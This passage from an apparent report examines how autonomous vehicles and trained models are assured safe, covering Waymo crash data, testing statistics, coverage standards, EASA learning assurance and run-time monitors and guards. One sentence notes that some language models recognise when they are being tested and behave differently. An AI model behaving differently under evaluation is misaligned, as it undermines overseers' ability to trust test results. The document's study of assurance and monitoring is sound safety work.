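Quartz, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reported in July 2026 that critics object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, that the data include few severe crashes, and that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides one independent check. According to Jang, its researchers found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police. This reduction is smaller than those in Waymo's own headline figures, which cover a different set of crashes, but it also favours Waymo.

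Jang also points out that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. Among comparable crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. The gap is in how bad crashes are once they happen, so the 42% doesn't apply to Waymo's overall safety advantage. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that trigger them have fallen just as much.

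A fairer comparison might be with a sober driver in a modern car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re made part of this comparison using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Comparing Waymo with sober drivers alone is harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

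### What breaks the calculation

The 3/r rule applies to one unchanged system, but Waymo's total combines many software releases. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk being insured. If a new release is worse, the combined record can fail to show it for a while because it includes hundreds of millions of miles on older releases. In March, Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the company would have to freeze its software for more than a year to collect 240 million miles on one version. Instead, it relies on a separate safety review of every release, but approving changes raises other problems.

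A new city can change the risk as much as new software can. Almost 90% of Waymo's miles come from three metropolitan areas, and good results in Phoenix don't show how the cars will handle unfamiliar junctions, pedestrians or weather. Waymo has reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but at the human benchmark rate, the fleet would have had only about two over the distance it drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have a 15% chance of the same result.

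The rule also treats every mile as an independent trial. If a hundred cars with the same software pass the same flooded underpass in one evening, they will probably all cope or all fail, so their hundred trips provide little more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by including the chance that one failure follows another. They find that a run without failures can sometimes reduce an assessor's confidence. A system whose failures are infrequent but come in clusters would also tend to run for long periods without failing.

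Tests also have to match the mix of situations the system will face in use. A million simulated miles on dry roads are little evidence of how a car will perform in rain, and a thousand near-copies of one picture provide much less evidence than a thousand different pictures. Testing mostly difficult cases is a good way to find faults, but engineers can't work out the everyday failure rate from the results unless they know how often those cases occur. Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

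Even a good test can mislead assessors if its records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. When the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the log may not show whether the monitor failed at all, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

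### Using earlier evidence to shorten a test

An approver usually has some evidence before testing begins, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with the test results. Suppose a self-driving car's death rate is either equal to the human rate or a tenth of it. An approver who initially considers the two equally likely needs about 260 million miles without a death to become 95% sure of the lower rate, while one who is already 90% sure of it needs only about 66 million.

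The saving is justified only if the 90% figure is justified. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a system needs a typical time to failure of a million hours but is tested for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets the million-hour requirement before the test begins.

Assessors can guard against wishful thinking with conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes. The assessor commits only to a limited statement, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses whichever set of beliefs fitting that statement gives the most pessimistic answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that strong confidence before road testing could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount, though the tests must still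 use the same version of the software.

Tests of separate parts can provide that confidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. Showing that by testing the whole car would take around 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many as testing the sensors separately.

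This reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. If heavy rain blinds two of the sensors together in one encounter in 5,000, the true failure rate is nearly twenty times the calculated rate. Testing a thousand encounters would probably not reveal these joint failures.

Simulation is another source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the risk of death, which road data can't yet settle. But the crashes all came from human mistakes, so the simulations can't reveal new ways a computer might cause deaths. Littlewood and Strigini argued more generally in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so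 the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks its results were correct.

A developer can also collect evidence while limiting the possible harm. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme that starts with a small fleet and uses its safe operation to justify slightly more exposure in the next period. The claim at each stage covers only the near future, so it needs much less evidence than a claim about the fleet's whole life. People still bear the risk in the early stages, so the scheme is easier to accept for a few slow taxis than for a reactor.

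### Better than a human, or an absolute target

Waymo's comparison uses human drivers as the standard, while aviation and process plants set absolute targets based on how often society or a plant can tolerate a given harm. At 25 miles per hour, the US road death rate is about one death per 3 million hours of driving. The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is more than 300 times stricter, and it applies to a failure that could kill everyone on board. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

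Comparing a machine's safety with that of people is practical because people crash often enough to provide good data, and a safer machine reduces harm even if it is far from perfect. Littlewood and Strigini accepted similar reasoning for robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could improve on surgeons who make frequent mistakes.

But the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a fleet could beat it overall while being worse for some people, such as wheelchair users. Waymo's figures show fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which rules out some obvious cases of this. Waymo also says that its comparison doesn't establish that its cars are "safe enough", which it decides before release through its own safety case.

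In a plant, doing better than a human operator can be far too low a standard. By HSE's figures, an operator typically fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, so 30 correct responses in a row would be enough to show that a model was better. If the model replaced a trip that is allowed to fail only once in a thousand demands, it would need 3,000 correct responses in a row, each to a realistic and properly different case. A model should therefore be compared with whatever it replaces, which for a safety function is usually a simple device with a much better record than a person.

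For stricter targets, engineers can rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that Britain's nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was developed. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station could fail no more than once in 10 million demands, so most of that reliability had to come from separate equipment. An approver could similarly limit the reliability claimed for a trained model to what its tests can support.

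## Assessing a model whose reasoning cannot be inspected

When testing falls short of a target, engineers who approve conventional software can also read the code, match it to the requirements and check that the tests have reached every part of it. But they learn almost nothing about what a trained model will do from reading its file, so they need other evidence.

### How engineers inspect written software

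Suppose a program must close a fuel tank's inlet valve if the level is above 90% while the pump is running, or if an operator presses stop. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which exposes requirements that nobody implemented. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find code that nobody asked for.

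Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) gives the rules for the two strictest levels. At level B, every decision in the code must come out both true and false at some point. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which each condition inside a decision has to change the result on its own. In the strictest version, according to *EQ-Robin* (2025), this takes a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and give opposite results. Four tests are enough for the valve:

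| Test | Level above 90% | Pump running | Stop pressed | Valve closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the effect of the level, tests 1 and 3 the effect of the pump, and tests 3 and 4 the effect of the stop button. If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", tests 2 and 3 would fail. Measuring coverage can't reveal a rule that the developers forgot, because there is no code for that rule to show up as untested.

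### What coverage misses in a trained model

Now suppose a very small model classifies the tank as full or not full from two features of a picture. The first feature is 1 if liquid shows at the top of the tank and 0 if not. The second is 1 if the picture has evening light and 0 if not. The model multiplies each feature by a weight set during training, adds the results and reports "full" if the total is above 0.5.

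With weights of 1 and 0, the model responds to the liquid and ignores the light. With weights of 0 and 1, it responds only to the light. An engineer tests both versions on a full tank in the evening and a half-empty tank at noon, and both give the right answers. The two tests also satisfy MC/DC, because the program has one decision with one condition, and the tests make it both true and false. Yet the second version will report that a full tank at noon is not full. Both versions run the same code with 100% coverage and differ only in their two weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

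A real network repeats this kind of calculation thousands of times, with up to millions of weights. In many networks, the only decision in the main calculation is whether to replace a negative total with zero. One picture usually produces both positive and negative totals, so a single test can run nearly all the code, even if the weights are random.

Tracing fails for the same reason. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a network's behaviour comes from its training process and weights, neither of which the requirements document specifies. No engineer can identify the weights that implement "recognise a full tank at noon", or delete the ones that implement no requirement.

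The same paper argues that networks also break the standard's assumption that the same input always gives the same output, but this isn't true of a model that has stopped learning. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a fixed model always gives the same response to an identical input. Its mistakes are repeatable, but nobody knows in advance which inputs cause them.

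### The 2017 analysis of ISO 26262

Car engineers ran into these problems early. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the car industry's main standard for limiting harm from faults. They found that machine learning affects the standard in five areas: hazards, types of fault, the use of training data, how much of the system is learned, and the software techniques it requires.

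The standard listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual components. About 40% of these 34 did not apply to a trained model, such as the rule against using one variable name for two purposes. Others worked unchanged. Engineers can still test values at the edge of a range, or deliberately break links in a network to see how the system responds. A walk-through, in which reviewers follow a component's logic step by step, would need adapting. Most of the strongly recommended techniques that still applied were for less dangerous functions.

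Salay and colleagues thought the specification was a deeper problem. ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify a component completely and then verify each stage of the design against that specification. A set of training pictures is always incomplete, so it can't replace the specification, and it may be impossible to write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues recommended ordinary programming for any function that developers can specify in full, and partial specifications for the rest. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall would remove some false detections. They also advised against using a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no separate components to assess and its internal structure can change whenever developers retrain it.

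Later standards, including ISO 21448, filled some of these gaps. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the data sets used to build and test a model and the argument that the model is safe. A month earlier, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) had found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that car standards covered data and a model's whole life cycle less thoroughly than general AI standards did. They saw no prospect of formally proving complex models safe at that stage, and concluded that most of the evidence would have to come from data.

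### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has turned this idea into a detailed scheme called learning assurance, set out in a 2024 concept paper as guidance ahead of binding rules. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements on inputs it has not seen before.

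Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA's version for machine learning is a W, with extra strokes in the middle for preparing the data, training the model and verifying the result. Developers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because steps such as rounding the weights can change its outputs.

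**Requirements on data.** Once developers have defined the operating domain, they set requirements for the data's origin, resolution, label accuracy and coverage of the domain. To check coverage, they can divide the domain into combinations of conditions, such as "night, rain, clean lens", and count the pictures in each. The data should also reflect how often each condition occurs in use. Both checks require judgement. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in a picture, and that assessing completeness usually takes a lot of expert work.

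EASA also wants performance results that cover all pairs of operating conditions. The ten road-scene features mentioned earlier have almost ten million combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of values. Testing the pairs is feasible, but it could miss a fault that appears only when night, rain and a dirty lens occur together.

Developers use one set of examples to train the model, another to compare versions during development, and a third for the final test. The test set can't share any examples with the other two, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen by fitting their incidental details. If developers study the test failures and adjust the model to fix them, the test set has influenced the design, and EASA warns that they may need a new one.

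**A limit on the error in service.** EASA asks developers to estimate how much worse the error rate could be in service than in development. One formula from learning theory limits the gap, with probability 1 − δ, to

√[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how many different patterns that type of model could fit. For a model with d of one million and ten million training pictures, the limit is about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Getting it down to one point would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that limits of this kind are often too loose for neural networks.

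A separate test set gives a much tighter limit on the error rate, because the calculation no longer depends on the model's complexity. With about 15,000 independent test pictures, developers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. This holds only for conditions that the pictures represent, and one percentage point is 100 times the failure rate allowed for a function that may fail once in 10,000 demands.

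Pai gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots as they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety analysis allows the model a 2 in 10,000 probability of missing signs per flight. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the model starts looking for the sign from 85 metres away, it has a little over a second, or 12 images, to detect it.

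If one detection were enough and the errors were independent, the model could miss 49% of the images and still meet the target. But mistakes tend to persist from one image to the next, as with the pedestrian's coat, so the developers need evidence of how the model performs over a vehicle's whole approach to a sign, as well as on single images. Pai's method requires a set number of detections in the 12 images before the system confirms a sign.

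### Small changes and hostile inputs

A model can pass its final test and still change its answer because of slight sensor noise. EASA asks developers to test for this throughout the operating domain. It also asks them to test the model in difficult conditions, such as fog and snow, and on inputs from outside the domain.

Developers should also look for adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen to make the model fail. A program can search for them by repeatedly altering a picture until the model's answer changes. Adding these pictures to the training data can make the model more robust. If the search finds nothing, though, the model may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

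The training process needs checking as well. Salay and colleagues noted that training twice on the same data can produce different models. EASA has developers vary the starting weights, or replace some of the data, to see how much the results change. If they change a lot, test results for one version are poor evidence of how the next will perform.

### Proving limited properties

Mathematical proof can cover more cases than any test. If noise can brighten or darken each pixel of a 100-by-100 picture by one step, or leave it unchanged, there are 3^10,000 possible pictures, far too many to try. Formal verification can sometimes prove that none of them changes the model's answer.

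However, the proof covers only small changes to that one picture, so it does not apply to a full tank seen from another angle. EASA considers formal methods promising but, for now, limited to local checks of this kind. Reluplex, an early tool, proved ten properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later comparison of tools for the same task found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

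Christensen and colleagues got a stronger result by choosing a task with a complete specification. A collision-avoidance system can use a table that gives the right advice for each combination of distance, direction and other conditions. For one such system, even a heavily reduced table needs more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. Working with simplified, open-source versions, the researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables and checked the networks' output against every entry. They stored the entries that the networks got wrong in a separate correction table.

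The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and with the corrections the system gives the specified answer for all of them. It needs nearly a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and over ten times less for vertical ones. The full systems have tables up to 10,000 times larger. The check also covers only the points in the table, but aircraft fly between them. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians, so this method is better suited to models that compress known answers than to models that interpret the world.

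### Building the assurance case

An approver needs to see how all this evidence fits together. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building that part of an assurance case. It has six stages, which Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe. For the tank camera, they might look like this:

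1. **Scope.** The team describes the tank, its surroundings and the whole system, and decides which safety requirements apply to the model.
2. **Model requirements.** "Prevent an overflow" becomes a limit on how often the model may miss a full tank, and another on false alarms.
3. **Data.** The pictures have to come from the same type of camera, carry correct labels, include enough full tanks and cover both day and night.
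4. **Training.** The team records its choices and the results of its own tests.
5. **Verification.** The team checks the model against the requirements, using data that the developers did not use.
6. **Deployment.** The team puts the model into the system, tests realistic situations and records its errors.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. A failure at stage 5 may send the team back to collect more data. An approver can follow the argument and ask, for example, why the team thinks 200 night-time pictures are enough.

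AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements from the wider system are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the rest of the assurance case, so it would not have caught the mistake behind MCAS. The original method also covers only models that learn from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Single actions often cannot be labelled safe or unsafe in reinforcement learning, so the requirements apply to a sequence of actions. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

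### Opaque failures

Some failures will get past all these checks. The hardest to deal with are opaque failures, in which the output looks normal, nothing signals a fault, and investigators can't find the cause afterwards. Suppose the camera model reports that a full tank is 60% full. The figure is believable, and no alarm sounds. After the spill, the engineers find that the camera works and the software ran as designed. They retrain the model and it now reads the picture correctly, but they can't tell what in the picture had misled it or which other pictures would have done the same.

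Khlaaf recommends terminology in which a program fails when it encounters a fault. Investigators normally trace the failure back to the fault. When a model's reasoning cannot be inspected, they cannot identify the fault, so they cannot confirm that a repair has removed it.

Complexity is a different problem from reasoning that cannot be inspected. The clash between two program threads described earlier can take months to find in a large program, but once engineers have found it, they can explain every step and show that the correction works. The stuck gauge at Buncefield also gave no warning, but people can understand that fault and look for it elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues' networks, by contrast, have only a few hundred nodes, yet a wrong answer from one of them may have no explanation beyond the weights.

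Whether investigators can explain a failure depends partly on preparation. Because a fixed model repeats its mistakes, investigators who have the original picture can change it piece by piece until the model answers correctly. If changing the light corrects the answer every time, they have found a cause. EASA therefore wants operators to record data for monitoring and accident investigations. It also wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output and check for inputs outside the operating domain, which run-time monitors can do. These measures can warn of failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, unless the confidence figure is wrong too.

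### What explanations can establish

Developers use explanation methods to try to make a model less opaque before anything goes wrong. EASA distinguishes explanations of a whole model from explanations of one output. For image networks, developers can visualise the patterns that parts of the network respond to, or draw a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected an output.

EASA wants explanations to help with three tasks: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, finding bias that remains after training, and confirming that the model has no unintended behaviour. Saliency maps are best suited to finding bias. If even one map for an image of a full tank highlights the evening sky, the developers have good reason to suspect that the model learned the wrong thing, and they can test it on images taken at noon.

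Confirming that a model has no unintended behaviour is much harder. A thousand maps that highlight the tank don't show that the model will ignore the sky in the next picture, just as a thousand correct answers don't rule out a rare error. A map also shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, so a highlight on the rim of the tank could mean liquid or a reflection. To replace code review, a method would have to describe the model's behaviour across the whole operating domain, and someone would have to check that the description was true.

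EASA gives explanations a supporting role for this reason. Its concept paper makes learning assurance a precondition for explainability and lists methods only as illustrations, because they apply mainly to image networks. EASA (2026) asks for a level of explanation that suits the use, alongside evidence on data, performance and robustness. A proposed new edition of the concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a developer may have to explain a long series of actions. Pai's 2025 method sets performance targets, and Christensen and colleagues' 2026 method checks every entry in a table. Both avoid the problem because they don't require anyone to understand how the network reaches its answers.

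### The dispute over black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and that the label "AI" doesn't justify less control or understanding. Aviation has become safe partly because investigators find the cause of each accident and the industry removes it everywhere, which would not be possible for a failure no one could explain. The association also wants human operators to keep sole authority over decisions, so its objection to AI goes beyond opacity.

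The opposing argument is that society already relies on components that nobody can inspect. No examiner can trace a pilot's decision through the brain. Regulators license pilots based on training, medical checks and observed performance, and a second pilot and strict procedures limit the harm from a mistake. Doctors have for decades prescribed some drugs based on trials, without fully knowing how the drugs work. On this view, an approver should accept an opaque model once tests have shown how well it performs and other equipment can contain its errors.

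The comparison with pilots is weak in some respects. A few hours in a simulator are good evidence about a pilot because examiners know a great deal about how people fail. Someone who recognises a runway at dusk will almost certainly recognise it at noon, but this kind of inference can fail for software, as it does for the two-weight model. Pilots can also report that they are confused, and a thousand pilots won't all misread the same sign on the same day. Being able to question a pilot is a limited advantage, though, because people often give mistaken accounts of their own decisions.

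Part of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. If it means tracing each output to reasons an assessor can check, the association's rule would exclude nearly every neural network. If it means knowing the model's limits, recording its inputs and being able to investigate its errors, a model that has gone through learning assurance might qualify.

EASA's current position depends on how much harm a failure could do. It will not initially accept trained models in components at levels A and B, where inspection and coverage rules are strictest, and it limits models that learn from unlabelled data to level D. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown a model for recognising runway signs can fit within conventional development processes at level C. This division makes sense because testing has limits. Good test data and a way to contain errors can make up for a lack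 of insight into the model when a function is allowed to fail once in a thousand demands. If it is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, tests can't provide enough evidence, and an approver would need something like Christensen and colleagues' complete check, or a design in which the model's errors can't cause the accident.

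## Limiting what a model can do with an independent guard

A guard can stop a model's error from causing an accident even if nobody can explain the error. The high-pressure trip on a reactor compares one measurement with one limit. It works the same way whether a person, a written program or a neural network let the pressure rise, and an engineer can test it by feeding it a signal above the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor a reactor core without a detailed model of what is happening inside. They recommend compensating for a weakly assured component by adding a strongly assured one, such as a guard.

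Of the older safeguards, an independent guard seems to need the least change for AI. But it works only if the danger shows up in something it can measure, early enough for a safe action to take effect.

### Three ways to contain a model

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises the three architectures in a draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469. Suppose a model sets the filling rate of a fuel tank. Engineers could add a backup built without AI, which takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup may be another controller or a safe action, such as closing the inlet valve. They could also put a supervisor between the model and the pump to keep every command within fixed limits. If the limit is 550 cubic metres an hour and the model outputs 900, the pump runs at 550. Or they could run several models and have a voter combine the answers.

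Egawa and Mariani reserve voting for cases where engineers have neither a backup nor known limits. That order of preference makes sense because a backup or a supervisor lets the safety argument depend on something simple, whereas a vote still depends on trained models, which may share the same faults.

Aircraft designers used similar arrangements long before they considered AI. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) reports that aerospace guidance from 1996 includes both a monitor and a backup among its listed designs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says monitors are also common in railways and nuclear plants because they limit how much of a system has to be highly trustworthy.

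As Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, TR 5469 doesn't fit every use of AI. It treats a model as a source of knowledge that ordinary software consults, for example to make a prediction. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s, a neural network instead helped generate the flight-control commands themselves, so that a pilot could fly normally with damaged control surfaces. Fixed limits for such a network would be hard to choose, because a damaged aircraft no longer responds as its designers expected.

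### A simple controller behind a complex one

Researchers have developed the backup idea furthest in the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor watches the system's state and hands control to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state the simple one can't handle. Engineers originally wanted a safe way to test new controllers and update control software on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and only later applied the design to deep learning.

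The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover from the results of the complex controller's commands, not whether those commands are good. Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes two minutes to close. At 550 cubic metres an hour, up to 18 more cubic metres will enter in that time, so the monitor has to act while the tank still has room for 18. If the model can raise the rate to 900, the tank needs room for 30. The switching point therefore depends on the worst command the model can give, however good its usual commands are. A supervisor that caps the filling rate lets the monitor act later.

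*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller doesn't need to do everything the complex one does. If a model schedules deliveries to ten tanks, its backup might only close ten valves. An airliner needs a more capable backup. According to lecture slides on Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the Boeing 777 pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with an older one based on the 747's.

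To prove that the simple controller can recover, engineers often have to make pessimistic assumptions, so the monitor may take over when nothing is wrong. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by recalculating the recoverable region for current conditions and choosing among several simple controllers. Their design for mobile robots stayed safe when they injected faults and when the complex controller was a model that had learned by imitation. The main alternative is a filter that continually corrects the model's commands, but Jäger and colleagues note that it can make the system chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

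### When a model needs its guard too often

Suppose a controller causes a demand for shutdown once every ten years, and the shutdown fails on 1% of demands. Multiplying the two, as in the earlier reactor example, gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every thousand years. If a model replaces the controller and causes ten demands a year, the result is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years.

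The second answer is unreliable because the formula assumes demands are rare. Much of the 1% usually comes from faults that stay hidden until someone tests the shutdown. Suppose the shutdown develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and the plant tests it every year. Each fault then stays hidden for an average of half a year, so the shutdown is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time.

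If demands come once in ten years, a test will usually find the fault first. If they come ten times a year, a demand will almost certainly come before the next test, so nearly every fault will lead to an accident. The accident rate is then close to the fault rate of 0.02 a year. It can't rise much above that, however many demands the model causes, as long as the plant repairs the shutdown system after each accident.

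Other failures don't have this ceiling. The shutdown may have no faults but be too slow for 1% of the situations the model creates. Each demand then carries its own 1% risk, so the accident rate is the full 0.1 a year. Depending on the type of failure, the model has made accidents about 20 to 100 times as frequent without any change to the shutdown.

This is why IEC 61508 measures dangerous failures per hour when demands come more often than about once a year. One hidden fault in 50 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which falls in the SIL 1 band. With rare demands, the same shutdown was on the border of SIL 2.

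A good guard can also greatly reduce the testing a model needs. By the 3/r rule, showing that a model without a guard causes less than one accident in a thousand years would take 3,000 years of operation without an accident. If a separate shutdown fails on only 1% of demands, the model only has to cause less than one demand in ten years. Showing that takes 30 years without a demand, or two years at 15 plants if conditions at the plants differ enough to count as separate tests. Demands also provide a warning. If the assurance case assumes one demand in ten years and the shutdown acts twice in the first six months, the plant can correct the assumption before anyone is hurt.

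### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and silent errors

No simple limit can show whether a model has interpreted a picture correctly, so developers have built monitors that check a model's inputs, outputs or internal values as it runs and reject answers that look unreliable. Many check for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls run-time monitoring critical for systems that may meet conditions nobody anticipated. In recent tests, how well monitoring worked depended heavily on the type of monitor and error.

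Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in landing pictures. One compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approved range. Another measured the picture's brightness and other simple properties, and rejected values that were rare in the training data. The third looked for internal values unlike those the network produced when it answered correctly. The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were new to the network. The network made errors on about 20% of the pictures by a strict standard.

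| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 21% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected a given share of pictures at random would catch about the same share of errors. Checking position or picture properties was barely better than random rejection, while checking internal values was about twice as good. Together, the monitors threw away correct answers for 31% of all pictures. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the pictures they accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor.

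Checking picture properties seemed more useful on pictures the researchers had degraded, but with heavy defocus blur it caught every error only by rejecting every picture. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, it caught 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They deliberately chose a simple check of picture properties, so a more elaborate one might do better.

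A monitor can also be trained to predict one particular failure. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to predict when a detector will miss a person. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model. On 2,693 everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

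Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three standard methods for identifying unfamiliar inputs. On the everyday photographs, these raised the share of people found to at most 65.5%. The detector was missing people in pictures much like its training data, so the methods had few unfamiliar inputs to flag.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, reported much better figures for a monitor based on a written rule. The rule required a network in a driving simulator to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs made difficult by rain, fog, glare and obstructions, the network broke the rule in 31 without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

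In both missed cases, the network had labelled a pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule to prevent this, but applying it requires knowing what the object really is. A simulator can supply that information, but a car on the road has to work it out from its sensors.

### Where guards fail

An automatic shutdown protects people only if stopping is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. On a power grid, a relay can protect an overloaded line by disconnecting it, but the current then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Yang and Wang suggest that a monitor could instead switch to a redundant component or reduce performance, for example by slowing a car and leaving more space ahead. Engineers then have to show that the equipment that takes over can keep the system going.

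Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing it. If a model has to recognise a pedestrian, its guard has to recognise the pedestrian too, and Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for such tasks. Engineers can sometimes give the guard an easier task, which might only be to detect with radar or lidar that something solid is in the car's path. The guard could then brake without identifying the object, though it couldn't tell that a person on the pavement was about to step out. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex architecture to perception, and favours using different algorithms or types of sensor because copies of a learned component can share design faults.

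A guard that uses the same sensor as the model may fail along with it, as could happen in the hydrogen-bunkering design. An attacker can exploit this weakness. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes false laser signals that impair obstacle detection and false satellite signals that corrupt a vehicle's position estimate. A second sensor of the same type might be vulnerable to the same attack.

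People may also switch a guard off because it trips too often. A monitor that checks ten pictures a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand will raise 36 false alarms an hour. If each one stops a production line, the staff will soon want to bypass the monitor. A shutdown system that normally fails on 1% of demands will fail on about 6% if staff bypass it for just 18 days a year. Needless trips can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes suddenly on a clear motorway.

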